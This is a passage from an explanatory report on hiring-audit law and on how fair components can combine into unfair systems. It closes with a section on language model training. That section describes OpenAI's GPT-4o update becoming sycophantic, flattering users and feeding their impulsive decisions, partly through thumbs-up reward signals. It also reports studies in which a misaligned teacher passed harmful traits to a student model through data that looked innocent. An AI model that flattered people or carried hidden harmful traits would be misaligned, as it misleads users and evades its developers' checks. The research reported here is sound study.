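The auditor must normally use historical data, meaning records of the tool's results for real candidates. Several employers can pool their records, and an employer may rely on the joint audit if it contributed data or has never used the tool. If there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data, for which DCWP set no standards. Unlike Meta, which uses surnames and ZIP codes, auditors may not infer a candidate's race or sex, so they must leave out anyone who didn't disclose it.

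The published summary must give the audit date, the data source, the number of applicants and the rate and ratio for each group, and the number of people whose sex or race was unknown. The rules leave much else to the auditor, including how to get access to the algorithm and interpret the evidence, as Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*.

### The city's sample calculation

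DCWP's rule includes a sample audit of a tool that screens resumes and schedules interviews. The vendor has pooled data from several employers.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47% | 0.979 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 408 | 204 | 50% | 0.97 |
| White | 797 | 412 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 44% | 0.84 |
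| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 119 | 52 | 44% | 0.85 |
| Asian | 616 | 302 | 49% | 0.95 |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 41 | 18 | 44% | 0.85 |
| Two or more races | 213 | 96 | 45% | 0.87 |

The first two rows compare women with men, and the rest compare each racial group with white applicants, who had the highest rate. All the ratios are above 0.8.

The Hispanic row contains an error. It lists 204 of 408 people as selected, but another table in the sample, which splits each race by sex, shows that the tool selected 90 of 205 Hispanic men and 82 of 190 Hispanic women, or 172 of 395 in total. The correct rate is 44%, and the ratio is 0.84, not 0.97. The figures for the other six racial groups add up correctly.

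The same table has one ratio below 0.8. The tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women, or 41.2%, compared with 52.2% of white men, which gives 0.789. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90, so this figure means little. The auditor could leave the ratio out, because the rule allows this for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the summary would still have to give the group's size and selection rate and explain the omission. The lowest remaining ratio would then be 0.806, for Black men.

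According to a note below the tables, the tool also assessed 250 people whose sex or race was unknown. If all 250 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the ratio for Black applicants would fall from 0.84 to 0.51. If it selected them all, Black applicants would have the highest selection rate of any group. Neither extreme is likely, but the published ratio is less certain than it looks.

### What the tables leave out

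The calculation starts with 2,571 applicants whose sex and race are known. It doesn't account for who saw the job ads, so it would give the hiring tool in the earlier ad-to-hire example a perfect 1.0. It also leaves out anyone who saw an ad and decided not to apply because of the ad's wording, the employer's reputation or the required notice that software would assess them.

The tables cover only the tool's selections, not the hiring decisions that follow. If recruiters interviewed all 1,222 people selected in the sample and hired 60 of the men and 30 of the women, women's hiring rate among all applicants would be 0.59 times men's, but the audit's ratio would still be 0.979. The federal Guidelines' "bottom line" approach would cover this disparity, so New York's audit is narrower than the 1978 rules its formula came from.

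The audit can also miss how an employer uses a tool's scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take a scored test, and 50 men and 50 women score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are men, women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview.

Pooling employers' data can hide a single employer's practices. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women for one employer, and 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women for the others. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.5 for the first employer but 0.95 for the pool, and every employer in the pool may publish the pooled figure.

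Even what counts as "the tool" can be unclear. One vendor's software may extract information from resumes, another's may rank the candidates, and the employer may set the cutoff. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, argue that a resume parser can be unbiased on its own but contribute to discrimination when combined with particular ranking software and cutoffs. They base this on a review of literature and regulations and did not test a working system.

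### How many employers published audits

Wright and colleagues recruited 155 students to look for audits as a job seeker might. In October and November 2023, the students searched 391 employers' websites, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Most of the employers were companies that had hired Cornell University graduates, so the sample leaned toward professional jobs. The researchers checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask about anything the students had missed.

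The study found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted audits and 12 notices.

These figures do not mean that 95% of the employers broke the law, because some may not have used hiring software and others may have decided that their software didn't influence hiring enough for the law to apply. An employer could also have sent its notices by email. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' inquiries, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Outsiders can't check such a decision, so a missing audit proves neither compliance nor a violation. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for this situation.

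The published audits looked favorable, with only nine of their 386 impact ratios below 0.8. That could mean the tools were treating groups similarly, but employers with poor results also had a reason not to publish them, since a low ratio could help someone sue.

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for more than a year and assembled a larger collection of 116 audits, from 44 reports that 31 organizations posted between July 2023 and November 2024. Of these audits, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding because each audit contains many ratios and only one has to be low. The low ratios all came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone.

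Missing information was a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some candidates was unknown, and in several audits these candidates far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8 under the extreme assumption that everyone with missing data belonged to the group whose ratio was being calculated. If the candidates with missing data had the same demographic mix as the others, 28% of the ratios would fall below 0.8.

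Some audits used test data with no clear connection to real hiring. One auditor generated candidates' scores with a random number function, and another audit used test data that produced identical selection rates for every group. Such data can give a ratio close to 1.0 however the tool treats real people. Vendors still made broad claims about their audits. One wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group.

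### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits government agencies, reviewed DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to a note to clients from the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, an article by Timko and Schmidt for a consulting firm that sells bias audits.

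DCWP had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving, for example, the auditor's independence and the data used. Both reviews started from researchers' lists of companies that had posted audits, so neither shows how many companies needed an audit but had none.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and closer review of audits. It declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, which leaves null compliance largely unaddressed.

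Enforcement may be getting stricter. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026), told clients to expect more aggressive action from DCWP under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, with more money and staff. That forecast concerns the department's work in general, so it is only weak evidence about hiring audits.

### Rules that reach job ads

The European Union and California have written rules on hiring software that start earlier in the pipeline.

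| Rules | Targeted job ads | Screening of applicants | Required testing | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Not covered | Covered | Yearly bias audit with impact ratios | Enforced from July 5, 2023 |
| EU AI Act | Covered | Covered | Risk management and a conformity assessment | Applies from December 2, 2027 |
| California regulations | Covered | Covered | None, but testing can serve as evidence | In effect since October 1, 2025 |

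Annex III of the EU AI Act lists recruitment systems as high-risk, including those intended "to place targeted job advertisements". Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use representative data and assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it. Employers that use these systems must monitor them and provide human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July delayed them to December 2, 2027 for recruitment systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

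The wording clearly fits software built to target job ads. It is less clear whether it fits a general ad auction such as Meta's, which delivers job ads along with ads for products such as shampoo. The Act also applies its requirements to each system separately, so small gaps could still compound across an ad tool and a screening tool.

California's Civil Rights Council, which writes the state's employment discrimination rules, adopted regulations on automated decisions in 2025. The regulations' examples include directing job ads or other recruiting materials to targeted groups. The regulations require no audit, but in a discrimination case, a court can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how recent and broad the testing was, and what the employer did about the results. An employer that tested only its screening tool would therefore have weaker evidence in a dispute about its ads.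 As in Europe, the wording covers an employer's targeting more clearly than a platform's ad delivery. State regulators were tightening scrutiny of hiring tools by mid-2026, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026).

### The case for a narrow audit

New York's approach has practical advantages. An employer can replace a screening tool or change its cutoff, but it can't rewrite Facebook's auction. It seems unfair to make the employer publish a poor result it can't improve.

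However, employers control parts of hiring that the New York audit doesn't measure. They conduct the interviews, make the offers, and choose the budget, goal and pictures for their ads. In the Facebook experiments, all three of those ad choices affected who saw the ads. But employers may have little control over the tool that the audit does cover. Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that employers often can't inspect a vendor's algorithm, and that vendors can cite trade secrets to refuse to take part in an audit. If employers should answer for what they control, the audit should at least continue through to hiring.

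A standard formula should also let a job seeker or regulator compare one tool with another, but in practice the results have been hard to compare. Gerchick and colleagues found that 54% of audits reported an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition. Some audits also pooled data from employers with different jobs and cutoffs. Stricter reporting rules could fix much of this without widening the audit.

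Cost is a stronger argument for limiting the audit, at least for leaving out job ads. A New York auditor can use records that employers and vendors already have, and several employers can share one audit. Auditing the ads would require data on people who never applied, which is far harder to get. Adding interviews and job offers would be easier, because the employer already knows which applicants it interviewed and hired.

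## Proofs that fair stages can form an unfair pipeline

An employer in New York can audit its screening tool and learn nothing about its interviews. Computer scientists have proved that a pipeline can be unfair even if every stage passes its own audit. Their proofs rely on exact definitions of fairness, and the outcome depends on which people each test includes.

### Two definitions

A decision satisfies equal opportunity if it accepts qualified people at the same rate in every group:

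Pr(accepted | qualified, group A) = Pr(accepted | qualified, group B)

The vertical bar means "given that". If a tool accepts 40 of 50 qualified men and 8 of 10 qualified women, both rates are 80% and the tool passes, no matter how it treats unqualified applicants. The impact ratio, by contrast, counts all applicants.

Individual fairness compares people instead of groups, and requires that similar people get similar chances:

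|p(u) − p(v)| ≤ D(u, v)

Here p(u) and p(v) are two people's chances of acceptance. The distance D(u, v), from 0 to 1, measures how much they differ in ways that matter for the decision. Two equally good candidates have a distance of 0, so their chances must be equal. If their distance is 0.1, their chances may differ by up to ten percentage points.

*The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (Chouldechova and Roth, 2018), a report on a workshop of about fifty experts, describes a weakness in each definition. Equal opportunity is easy to check but protects only the average member of a group. Individual fairness protects everyone but requires a measure of how similar any two people are. Choosing that measure is itself a hard question about fairness, and the proofs assume it has already been settled.

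### Two filters that each pass the test

Suppose groups A and B each contain 100 qualified people, who must pass two filters. An auditor tests each filter on all 200 people and finds that it accepts 50 from each group, so both filters satisfy equal opportunity. But in group A both filters accept the same 50 people, while in group B the second filter accepts only the 50 people whom the first rejects. The full pipeline therefore accepts 50 people from group A and none from group B.

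| Test | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Filter 1, on everyone | 50 of 100 pass | 50 of 100 pass |
| Filter 2, on everyone | 50 of 100 pass | 50 of 100 pass |
| Filter 2, on survivors of filter 1 | 50 of 50 pass | 0 of 50 pass |
| Both filters in sequence | 50 of 100 pass | 0 of 100 pass |

Testing the second filter only on people who passed the first reveals the problem. However, that test misses any skew in who reached the second filter, as the hiring tool's audit did in the earlier ad-to-hire example. New York's audits can have either blind spot because some use historical data and others use test data.

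Gradwohl, Shapira and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Fairness under Competition*, derived a formula that gives the size of the gap:

gap = σ₁ × σ₂ × |ρ(A) − ρ(B)|

For each filter, σ is √[β(1 − β)], where β is the share of qualified people it rejects. The correlation ρ measures how closely the two filters' decisions match for the qualified members of a group. In the example, ρ is 1 for group A, where the decisions always match, and −1 for group B, where they never match. Each σ is 0.5 and the correlations differ by 2, so the gap is 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.5.

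Gradwohl and colleagues studied competing lenders, where a borrower needs only one acceptance. Disagreement between decision-makers then helps applicants, instead of hurting them as it does when they need two acceptances. The gap is the same size but favors the other group. If the filters were two banks, everyone in group B would get a loan, but only half of group A would.

Perfect agreement in one group and perfect disagreement in the other would be strange, but milder differences can arise easily. In one of the paper's examples, two lenders each have enough data on one group but too little on another, so they buy the same outside model for the second group. Suppose every model wrongly rejects 20% of creditworthy people, and the lenders' own models make errors independently. A creditworthy person in the first group then has a 4% chance (0.2 × 0.2) of being rejected by both lenders, compared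 with 20% in the second group, even though each lender satisfies equal opportunity.

Adding a human decision-maker doesn't necessarily make a pipeline fair. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (2024) covers systems in which software decides some cases and passes the rest to a person. In one of its examples, the software and the person are each fair but the combination is not, because a model that is fair across all cases may be unfair on the cases it keeps. Suppose half the qualified people in each group have long résumés. If the software decided every case, it would accept only the long résumés in group A and only the short ones in group B, which is 50% of each group. A recruiter would also accept 50% of each group, regardless of résumé length. If the software decides the long résumés and the recruiter decides the short ones, 75% of qualified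 people in group A are accepted, but only 25% in group B.

### When fairness carries through a hiring pipeline

Bower and colleagues analyzed a company that chooses whom to interview and then hires some of the interviewees. They used a version of equal opportunity that allows a deliberate preference for a minority:

(1 + ε) × Pr(hired | qualified, majority) ≤ Pr(hired | qualified, minority)

When ε is 0, qualified minority candidates must do at least as well as qualified majority candidates. When it is 0.1, their chances must be at least 10% higher. Bower and colleagues proved that fairness carries through the pipeline under three conditions:

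- Among people qualified for the job, minority candidates are at least 1 + ε times as likely as majority candidates to get an interview.
- Among qualified people who get an interview, minority candidates are at least 1 + δ times as likely to get the job.
- The company hires nobody without an interview.

Qualified minority candidates are then at least (1 + ε)(1 + δ) times as likely to get the job. This is the product rule for stage ratios, applied only to qualified people. With preferences of 10% and 20%, the factor is 1.32. The expected result does not depend on which stage applies a given preference, which could matter to a company that finds a preference easier to defend in interviews than in hiring.

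The two-filter example violates the second condition, because the second filter looked fair only in a test on everyone.

The first condition is harder to meet in practice because it requires the interview stage to be fair to people qualified for the job, while recruiters may look only for a good résumé. Bower and colleagues describe a candidate who could do the job but has a poor résumé because nobody ever explained how to write one. Suppose the majority and the minority each have 100 people qualified for the job, but 80 of those in the majority have good résumés and only 40 in the minority do. The company interviews everyone with a good résumé and nobody else, then hires half of the qualified interviewees from each group. Each stage treats the people it considers qualified equally, but the company hires 40 qualified people from the majority and 20 from the minority.

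Bower and colleagues think the condition is reasonable when one organization controls both stages. It is less likely to hold when the stages have different goals. *From Models to Systems* (2024) identifies the same risk in recommender systems, where the step that picks a shortlist may be optimized for a different outcome from the step that ranks it.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), a survey, concludes from results like these that an analysis of bias must cover the whole system, not its pieces. That is slightly too strong for equal opportunity, because separate audits can be combined if each one tests the people who reach its stage and all of them define "qualified" by the final decision. New York's audits can't be combined this way because they don't measure who is qualified.

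### Fair advertisers competing for one slot

In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) studied what happens when separate decisions compete for the same person. In their main example, a job advertiser and a seller of household goods want the same ad slot. Each bids fairly by its own standard, so the job advertiser is equally likely to bid for people who are equally suited to the job, and the seller does the same for household goods.

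Suppose a woman and a man are equally qualified for the job, and the job advertiser bids for each of them 50% of the time. The woman has just had a baby and is much more likely to buy household goods. The seller bids for her 80% of the time and for the man 20% of the time, which is fair for that product because their needs differ. If the seller always outbids the employer, a person sees the job ad only when the seller doesn't bid:

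chance of seeing the job ad = (1 − chance that the seller bids) × chance that the employer bids

This is 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% for the woman and 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% for the man. The distance between them for the job is 0, so individual fairness allows no gap. Lambrecht and Tucker's evidence on the STEM ad fits this pattern.

Dwork and Ilvento proved that for any two tasks and any tie-breaking rule, there are bidders that are fair separately but produce an unfair result together. This holds as long as, for each task, at least two people are neither identical nor completely different. In their solution, the platform picks one of the two advertisers at random before looking at the person, using the same odds for everyone, and only that advertiser may bid.

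| How the platform fills the slot | Woman sees job ad | Man sees job ad | Woman's slot filled | Man's slot filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller wins every tie | 10% | 40% | 90% | 60% |
| Coin toss settles each tie | 30% | 45% | 90% | 60% |
| Coin toss picks the advertiser first | 25% | 25% | 65% | 35% |

The last method restores fairness for both ads without cooperation between the advertisers. Its main drawback is that the slot stays empty more often, which an ad platform would be reluctant to accept.

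An employer might instead bid more for women until the job ad reaches both sexes equally, but Dwork and Ilvento show that this can still exclude new mothers. Suppose there are 100 qualified men and 100 qualified women, half of the women are new mothers, and the seller outbids the employer for every new mother. At first the job ad reaches 50 men and 25 women. The employer then raises its bids for women and reaches all 50 who aren't new mothers. An audit by sex finds parity, but no new mothers see the ad. The employer may not even know which women are new mothers, since the law can forbid it to collect that information.

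Fair stages can also produce an unfair result when they don't compete with each other. In another of their examples, a university admits ten equally able students, two of whom can already pay the fees. The financial aid office then holds a lottery that gives all ten the same chance of full funding. Both offices treat the students identically, but the two who can pay can attend whatever the lottery result, while the other eight can attend only if they win.

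Chouldechova and Roth contrast these results with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much an analysis can reveal about any one person. When several analyses use the same data, their combined privacy loss has a known maximum, so designers can check each analysis separately and keep the total below a set limit. Fairness has no such general rule, and Dwork and Ilvento note that adding a component can make a system more or less fair.

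### Unfair parts that form a fair whole

Dwork and Ilvento also show that components that look unfair can form a fair system. In a toy example from Bower and colleagues, the hiring stage reverses a preference at the interview stage. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that component tests, without an understanding of the whole system, are not a safe basis for judging it fair or unfair.

Gradwohl and colleagues describe a case in which correcting each component makes the combined outcome unequal. Two lenders each wrongly reject 10% of creditworthy people in group A and 20% in group B, so neither satisfies equal opportunity. They reject the same people in group A, so 10% can't get a loan from either lender. Their errors only partly overlap in group B, where 10% also can't get a loan from either, so the combined outcome is equal.

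Now suppose a regulator makes each lender reduce its error rate for group B to 10%, and each does so by approving a random half of the creditworthy people in group B whom it used to reject. Only a quarter of the people both lenders used to reject will still be rejected by both, so 2.5% of group B can't get a loan, compared with 10% of group A. The market is now unfair even though each lender is fair. But no creditworthy person is worse off, so the larger gap alone would be a poor reason to oppose the change.

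### Why two stages are enough

In a hiring pipeline, a person's outcome often depends on who else passed the earlier stages. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, studied a company that hires a team and later gives its members bonuses or promotions. They proved that the pipeline can be arbitrarily unfair even if hiring is individually fair and the later stage treats similar members of the same team similarly.

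Suppose ten equally qualified people form five fixed pairs, and a company hires one pair at random, so each person has a 20% chance of being hired. The manager then promotes both hires if they are one particular pair, and promotes nobody otherwise. Hiring is fair, and the manager always treats teammates the same. But two of the ten are certain to be promoted if hired, while the other eight have no chance, which is the largest possible difference between equally qualified people.

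Fairness within a team does not limit how the manager treats people who are never on the same team. Two stages are enough to exploit this loophole, because the first can determine who competes with whom.

This can happen without ill intent. The paper compares two five-person teams under two ordinary bonus schemes. Alice and Frank are equally qualified, each with a score of 0.8, but Alice has stronger teammates.

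| | Team's average score | Share of a fixed bonus pool of 100 | Equal bonus based on team average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.6 | 35 | 60 |
| Frank | 0.4 | 57 | 40 |

Alice has an equally strong colleague, so she has to split the top bonus under the fixed pool but benefits under the equal bonus. A company might put its most talented minority employees on the same teams so that they can support one another, and spread talented majority employees across the others. The minority employees would then be in Alice's position and lose out under the fixed pool. If the company instead made each of them the only talented person on a weak team, they would be in Frank's position and lose out under the equal bonus. The people who design the hiring process can't tell which policy is fair without knowing how the company will pay its staff.

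### What a simple audit would miss

An auditor of the hiring stage would find that similar people had similar chances of joining a team, and an auditor of the bonus stage would find that similar teammates got similar bonuses. Comparing the average quality of teams would catch the two policies above, but Dwork and colleagues show that a company could evade this check too.

Suppose a minority and a majority group each have four candidates, with scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The company pairs each of the three lower-scoring minority candidates with a majority candidate who scores 0.1 higher, and pairs the minority candidate who scores 0.8 with the majority candidate who scores 0.5. It then hires one pair at random and promotes the better member. Everyone has the same 25% chance of being hired, and every promotion appears to reward merit. But the majority candidate would be promoted in three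 of the four pairs, even though the groups are equally talented.

A hard cutoff between nearly equal candidates would violate individual fairness within a team. A softer rule could limit the difference in promotion chances to ten percentage points for candidates whose scores are 0.1 apart. This would reduce the effect but not remove it. The minority candidate with a score of 0.7 could have a 45% chance of promotion after being hired, compared with 55% for the majority candidate with the same score. Dwork and colleagues also give a practical method for choosing among a company's preferred teams in a way that passes the fairness test for hiring, so a malicious company could build such a pipeline on purpose.

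Even measuring final outcomes can miss unfairness if the measurement covers only overall chances. Suppose two candidates have a distance of 0.1, never appear on the same team, and each have a 10% chance of being hired. Once hired, one has a 90% chance of promotion and the other 10%. Their overall chances of being hired and promoted are therefore 9% and 1%. The eight-point gap is within the ten points that individual fairness allows at that distance, but the two employees would probably not consider their jobs equally good. Dwork and colleagues therefore also define fairness among people who were selected, and suggest that this version matters most when the later decision comes long after the first.

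### What restores a guarantee

A company could design and test the whole pipeline as one unit, but it would then have to reconsider its hiring process whenever it changed its bonuses. Dwork and colleagues instead propose that the people running the later stage commit to a policy that limits how much a person's score can depend on their team. The people designing the earlier stage then choose a hiring method that is fair under every scoring rule the policy permits.

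The policy takes the form of another distance:

δ((C₁, u), (C₂, v)) = largest possible value of |f(C₁, u) − f(C₂, v)| under any permitted scoring rule f

This is the largest possible difference between person u's score on team C₁ and person v's score on team C₂. The hiring stage has to give similar people similar chances of joining teams where they would receive similar scores. If it does, the whole pipeline is individually fair, up to a constant factor, whichever permitted rule the company later adopts.

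If scores ignore the team entirely, any individually fair hiring method works and the two stages need no coordination. Under a more realistic policy, if one person took another's place on a team, their scores would differ by no more than the distance between them. The company can then guarantee fair overall chances by considering applicants in random order and applying a fair test to each until the team is full, accepting everyone who remains if there are only just enough people left to fill it. Fairness among those hired requires a different method, in which the company enters every applicant in a fair lottery and draws the team at random from the winners, repeating the lottery if too few win.

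Under some scoring rules, no fair hiring method can give identical people equal expected scores. Suppose a company hires two of three identical people, and the manager would score both members of one pair 0, both members of another 0.5, and both members of the third 1. To hire fairly, the company must choose each pair with equal probability. The three people's expected scores are then 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, counting a person who isn't hired as 0. To equalize these scores while still hiring fairly, the company would have to change the scoring rule.

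### How often real systems fail

These proofs construct examples of unfair systems made from fair components. The examples show that fair components don't guarantee a fair system, but not how often fair components form an unfair one. An auditor can't infer from them that a particular pipeline is unfair.

Gradwohl and colleagues looked for the problem in about 890,000 loans from Lending Club, an online lending company. The public data had no demographic information, so they compared borrowers with and without a mortgage. They trained pairs of simple models to act as competing lenders, adjusted each model for equal opportunity, and checked whether the combined outcome became less equal. In three experiments, this happened in nearly 80% of runs when the models had 300 training examples, but in 30%, 16% and 17% of runs when they had 100,000. The gaps could be tiny, as in one run where the adjustments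 raised the combined gap from 0.02 to 0.44 percentage points.

*Practical Compositional Fairness* (Wang, Thain and colleagues, 2019) reports a more encouraging result from Google. It begins with a small example of failure, in which a system ranks four books by multiplying each book's predicted chance of a click by its predicted rating.

| Author of book | Predicted click | Predicted rating | Product |
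|---|---|---|---|
| Non-white | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Non-white | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| White | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| White | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |

Ranking by clicks alone or by ratings alone puts one non-white author first and the other last, so the two groups get equal exposure. Ranking by the product of the two puts both white authors on top. But when Wang and colleagues ran tests on several datasets and a large recommender system in real use, they found that making each component fairer separately made the whole system largely fair, although fixing only one component did not.

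This is good evidence that separate fixes can work, but the system differed from a hiring pipeline. All its components scored the same items, and their scores were combined, so no component received only the items that another had passed. The researchers could also measure the final ranking to confirm that the fixes had worked, which an employer that audits only its screening tool can't do.

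## Training effects in language models that checks of single parts missed

Language models are trained in stages, and each stage starts from the model that the previous stage produced. A fault can therefore enter early and remain in the finished model.

Training usually begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company then fine-tunes the model by training it further on ideal responses that people or existing models wrote. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, and the training system rates them and adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. The ratings come from reward signals, which are scores for qualities such as correctness, safety or popularity with users, and are only proxies for how good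 a response is.

### The update that made ChatGPT flattering

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first account of the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

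The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback from users, memory and fresher data. The feedback change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI then evaluated the combined model in four ways.

| Check before release | What it covered | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good results |
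| Hands-on testing by experts | Whether the model felt helpful and respectful | Some concern about tone and style; some testers thought the behavior "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Nothing that blocked the release |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |

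None of these checks specifically measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some testers were vaguely uneasy, but the numbers were good and the company relied on them. It later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was especially unlikely to catch the problem because it counted thumbs-up ratings, which the update had partly trained the model to earn. If people tend to reward agreeable responses, a more agreeable model will score well in both training and the test. OpenAI also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Someone might give a thumbs-up to a response that calls a bad business plan brilliant, then regret following the plan months later.

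### How good changes can combine badly

OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A simplified calculation shows how this could happen even if each change seemed safe.

Suppose the training system compares a candid response with a flattering one. The primary signal scores the candid response 3 points higher, while each of two new signals scores the flattering response 4 points higher. If the developers add one new signal and give it 30% of the weight, the candid response still wins:

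0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 4 = 0.9

If they add both, at 30% each, the primary signal keeps only 40% of the weight, and the flattering response wins:

0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = −1.2

A developer who tried either signal alone would have seen candor win. With both signals in place, reinforcement learning pushes the model toward flattery.

OpenAI did not publish its weights, and the feedback signal is the only new reward it described, so the other changes may have contributed differently. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, which would have been a good way to check it.

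As in the proofs about fair components, testing the parts separately could not rule out a bad combination. OpenAI also tested the combination, but access to the whole system was not enough without a measure of the relevant behavior.

On May 2, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. Behavior problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a release even if user tests looked good. OpenAI also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It had already said it would change how it used feedback to emphasize long-term satisfaction. OpenAI made these commitments within days of the rollback, so they show what it thought had gone wrong but don't show whether the new process works.

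### Traits that pass through number lists

Developers often train a "student" model on the output of a "teacher" model, for example to make a cheaper version of the teacher. This is called distillation. The teacher may be gone by the time anyone uses the student, whereas a system that joins several models still contains them all when it is used.

In July 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can acquire a teacher model's traits from data that seem unrelated to them. They called this subliminal learning. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) summarizes the version published in Nature in April 2026. The researchers instructed the teacher, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to have a favorite animal or tree and then had it produce only numbers. They trained a student on those numbers without giving it the teacher's instructions. When questioned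 later, the student mentioned the teacher's favorite more than 60% of the time.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the task. The teacher receives five numbers and has to continue the sequence with up to ten more, each of at most three digits. The researchers discard any response that contains anything else, such as the word "owl".

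Several comparisons help to rule out simpler explanations:

- A student that learned from a teacher with no favorite mentioned the animal or tree only 12% of the time, so training on numbers was not enough to produce the preference.
- The effect occurred mainly when the teacher and student were the same underlying model. If the lists had contained a readable hint about owls, other capable models should have picked it up too.
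- Shuffling the numbers across all the teacher's responses sharply reduced the effect in a smaller version of GPT-4.1, according to Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. The order of the numbers, or their match with the prompts, therefore seemed to matter more than which numbers appeared.

Cloud and colleagues also found the effect when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. In another experiment, they used a misaligned teacher, one that behaved in harmful ways its developers would not want. They removed numbers with negative associations from its output, but the student still became misaligned. Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* takes its title from a student's reply to a user who was fed up with her husband.

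### Why a shared starting point matters

A toy model with two adjustable weights, a and b, shows how a preference can travel through unrelated data. Weight a determines how strongly the model favors owls, and the numbers the model writes depend on a + b. Both weights start at 0. Training the teacher to favor owls raises a to 1, which also raises a + b to 1.

The student starts with the same weights and learns only to match the teacher's a + b. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts each weight according to its effect on the error. The two weights have equal effects, so both rise to 0.5. The student now favors owls half as strongly as the teacher, although no training example included owls.

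In a different model, the numbers might depend on b − a. Matching the teacher's value of 1 would then raise b to 0.5 and lower a to −0.5, making the student less likely to favor owls. The same data would have the opposite effect because the student's weights connect to its outputs differently.

Cloud and colleagues proved a general result about teacher and student models that start from the same weights. As Tang and colleagues describe it, training the student on the teacher's outputs by gradient descent moves it in a direction aligned with the teacher, under suitable conditions. This holds even if the outputs are unrelated to the trait.

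In the owl experiment, however, the teacher had the same weights as the student and differed only in its instructions. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation for that case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. Instructions to love an animal cause a fairly consistent shift, known as a steering vector, in the model's activations, the internal values it computes while processing text. When Blank and colleagues removed this shift while the teacher was writing its numbers, students acquired almost none of the trait. Students did acquire the trait when they applied the shift to a teacher without the instructions.

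This also helps explain why some traits don't pass on. Blank and colleagues tested preferences for 16 animals in the Qwen model. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, the shift did not change which animal the model named as its favorite, and student models did not acquire those preferences.

### How general the effect is

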